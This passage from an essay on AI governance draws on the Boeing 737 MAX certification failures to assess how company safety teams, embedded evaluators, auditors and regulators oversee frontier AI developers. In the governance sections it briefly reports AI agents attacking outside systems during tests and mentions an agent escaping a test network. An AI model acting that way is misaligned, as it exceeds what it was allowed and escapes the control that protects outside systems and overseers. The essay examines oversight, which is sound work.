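People at nearly every layer failed to pass warnings on. The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would disable it. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

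In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours after Boeing managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash.

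Leveson's four conditions show where the FAA's control broke down:

| What a controller needs | The FAA's position |
|---|---|
| A goal | Yes, safe aircraft, though its rules did not cover every danger |
| Ability to act | Yes, it could refuse to certify the aircraft |
| A model of the system | Out of date, because key officials knew only the weaker MCAS |
| Information about its state | Poor, because Boeing's representatives did not pass on their concerns |

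Better information might not have been enough, because the House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. The committee blames "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it regulated. The international team writes, with more restraint, of "inadequate awareness". Both agree that a design can comply with the rules and still be unsafe. Boeing was not required to share the simulator result. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and penalises supervisors who interfere with employees acting on the agency's behalf.

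### The same layers in AI

#### Safety teams and embedded assessors

A developer's own safety team works most closely with the model and usually learns of problems first. Its power depends on the executives it reports to, who also want to release products. The international review of the Boeing 737 MAX recommended that aircraft makers have a safety group separate from the designers, with the authority to influence the design. An AI safety team that can advise against a release but not delay it falls short of this recommendation.

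Outside researchers who work inside AI companies are the nearest equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the non-profit METR had access similar to that of employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four groups that study AI models (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

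Some limits on publication are sensible, because describing a way past a model's safeguards before the company has fixed it would help attackers. But the same limits could hide a serious fault from customers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A regulator with the full report could check whether each redaction protected security or only the company's reputation.

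Anthropic compares the METR staff with resident bank examiners, but the comparison fits their access better than their powers. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only report what it finds, and Anthropic granted its access voluntarily.

#### Auditors

Auditors are the next layer of oversight, and most of that layer does not exist yet. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The deadlines put into practice a voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September.

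Illinois has gone further with a law that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, but a developer may release several models between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

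An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it, much as Boeing's representatives did. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing but also know how it works now. They report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential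 information.

#### Governments and international bodies

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Stan reported in August 2026 that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents attacked outside systems during tests.

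If the investigations go ahead, they will show whether the Commission can use these powers. It has already found OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient, which suggests that company reports are a weak way to measure risk. The Commission would depend less on such reports if it evaluated models itself, but it would need to recruit enough specialists. The FAA also had the power to examine MCAS, but lacked the staff and awareness to do it well.

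No international body audits governments' oversight of AI as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation. The closest substitute is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a desk study that uses public information up to August 2026 to assess how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in testing models, verifying compliance or holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public documents can show that a country has an AI safety office, but not whether its staff have ever inspected a model. Aviation auditors visit countries partly to check whether regulators carry out their inspections in practice.

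### Who lacks what

| Overseer | Authority | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | As much as executives allow | The most | Little |
| METR at Anthropic | None beyond its reports | Similar to employees' | Partial, since Anthropic grants access and can redact |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | None beyond their reports | Within an agreed scope | Partial, since OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
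| Auditors under the White House accord | Rests on a voluntary promise | Not yet clear | Doubtful, since companies hire them |
| Auditors under Illinois law | The law requires the audit from 2028 | At least a yearly look | Required by law |
| European Commission | Strong | Largely from companies so far | Strong |
| International bodies | None | Mostly public documents | Varies |

No layer combines all three. The NRC comes close, because it employs the inspector on site and can also shut the plant. For AI, the assessors and the regulator could achieve something similar if the assessors had to tell the regulator about serious dangers and the company had no right to edit their reports. The drawback is that staff may speak less freely to someone who reports to a regulator. The nuclear industry accepts this drawback and uses both inspectors, who can act on what they find, and colleagues from other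 plants, who keep their findings confidential.

All the overseers in the table deal mainly with developers, and few follow what happens when hospitals, banks and employers use the models. Leveson's two chains make this gap easy to see. For example, none of the overseers is responsible for tracking the hiring model's applicants from one employer to the next. In medicine, the hospital fills part of the equivalent gap by deciding who may use a procedure and monitoring the results.

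### Can AI borrow from these sectors?

Many researchers doubt that lessons from nuclear technology apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, its development is fast and uncertain, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

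Hatz replies that comparing the two fields can be useful even where they differ, because it can supply concepts, show which policies are unlikely to work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fairly modest defence, since a government that knows what is unlikely to work may still not know what to build. Much of the literature Hatz reviews also concerns arms races and treaties, which have little to do with how a regulator inspects a power station. A better reply for everyday oversight is that the division of duties can transfer even if the technical standards cannot. Someone has to run the system, someone the operator cannot dismiss has to check it, and someone has to be able to stop it.

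The objection that AI changes too fast partly supports this division. Rasmussen notes that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, and that faster technology led lawmakers to rely more on a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Under that duty, companies work out the details and must document how they comply. Leveson likewise describes delegation to lower layers as a common way to cope with slow rule-making. The MAX shows that delegation can fail if the regulator doesn't stay informed. When a technology changes faster, the regulator needs new information more often, because its knowledge goes out of date sooner.

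The lack of a fixed use is harder to deal with, because aircraft approvals and device classes both depend on knowing what a product is for. Lawmakers can make the developer responsible for the model's general abilities and each deployer responsible for its own use, as the EU's AI Act partly does. This works only if the developer discloses its assumptions and deployers report when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a hospital that uses a model with Polish-speaking patients needs to know if the developer tested it only in English.

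The strongest objection is that there is no agreed safety standard. Without one, an auditor can describe a company's practices but has no firm basis for failing it. History also suggests that good institutions cannot make up for missing science. Leveson recounts how high-pressure steam engines kept exploding in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers added safety devices, but these worked poorly because nobody properly understood how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers understood these processes. On this view, AI auditors could confirm that a company keeps its promises long before they can say whether those promises are enough.

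However, standards in older industries are less settled than the objection implies. The Boeing 737 MAX passed its certification, and *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that most of the tools safety engineers use are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about why accidents happen. Checking whether companies keep their promises would also have some value now. Without a theory of how models think, such checks could still show whether a test network was really closed or whether anyone read a monitor's alarms.

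Rasmussen would have opposed copying one sector's system wholesale. He distinguished three kinds of hazard and argued that each needs its own form of control. Where accidents are frequent and small, as on building sites, managers can count injuries and see whether the number falls. Where accidents are rarer and larger, such as hotel fires or plane crashes, engineers improve the design after each one. Where a single accident would be unacceptable, as in nuclear power, engineers have to predict how it could happen and build independent defences beforehand.

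AI poses all three kinds of hazard, sometimes in the same product. Overseers can use statistics to track distress among chatbot users, as factories do for injuries, and can investigate an agent's escape from a test network as they would a crash. They cannot, however, wait for an accident to learn whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Overseers need information, authority and independence in each case, but a body that is good at interpreting injury statistics may be unable to judge whether a laboratory's defences would work.
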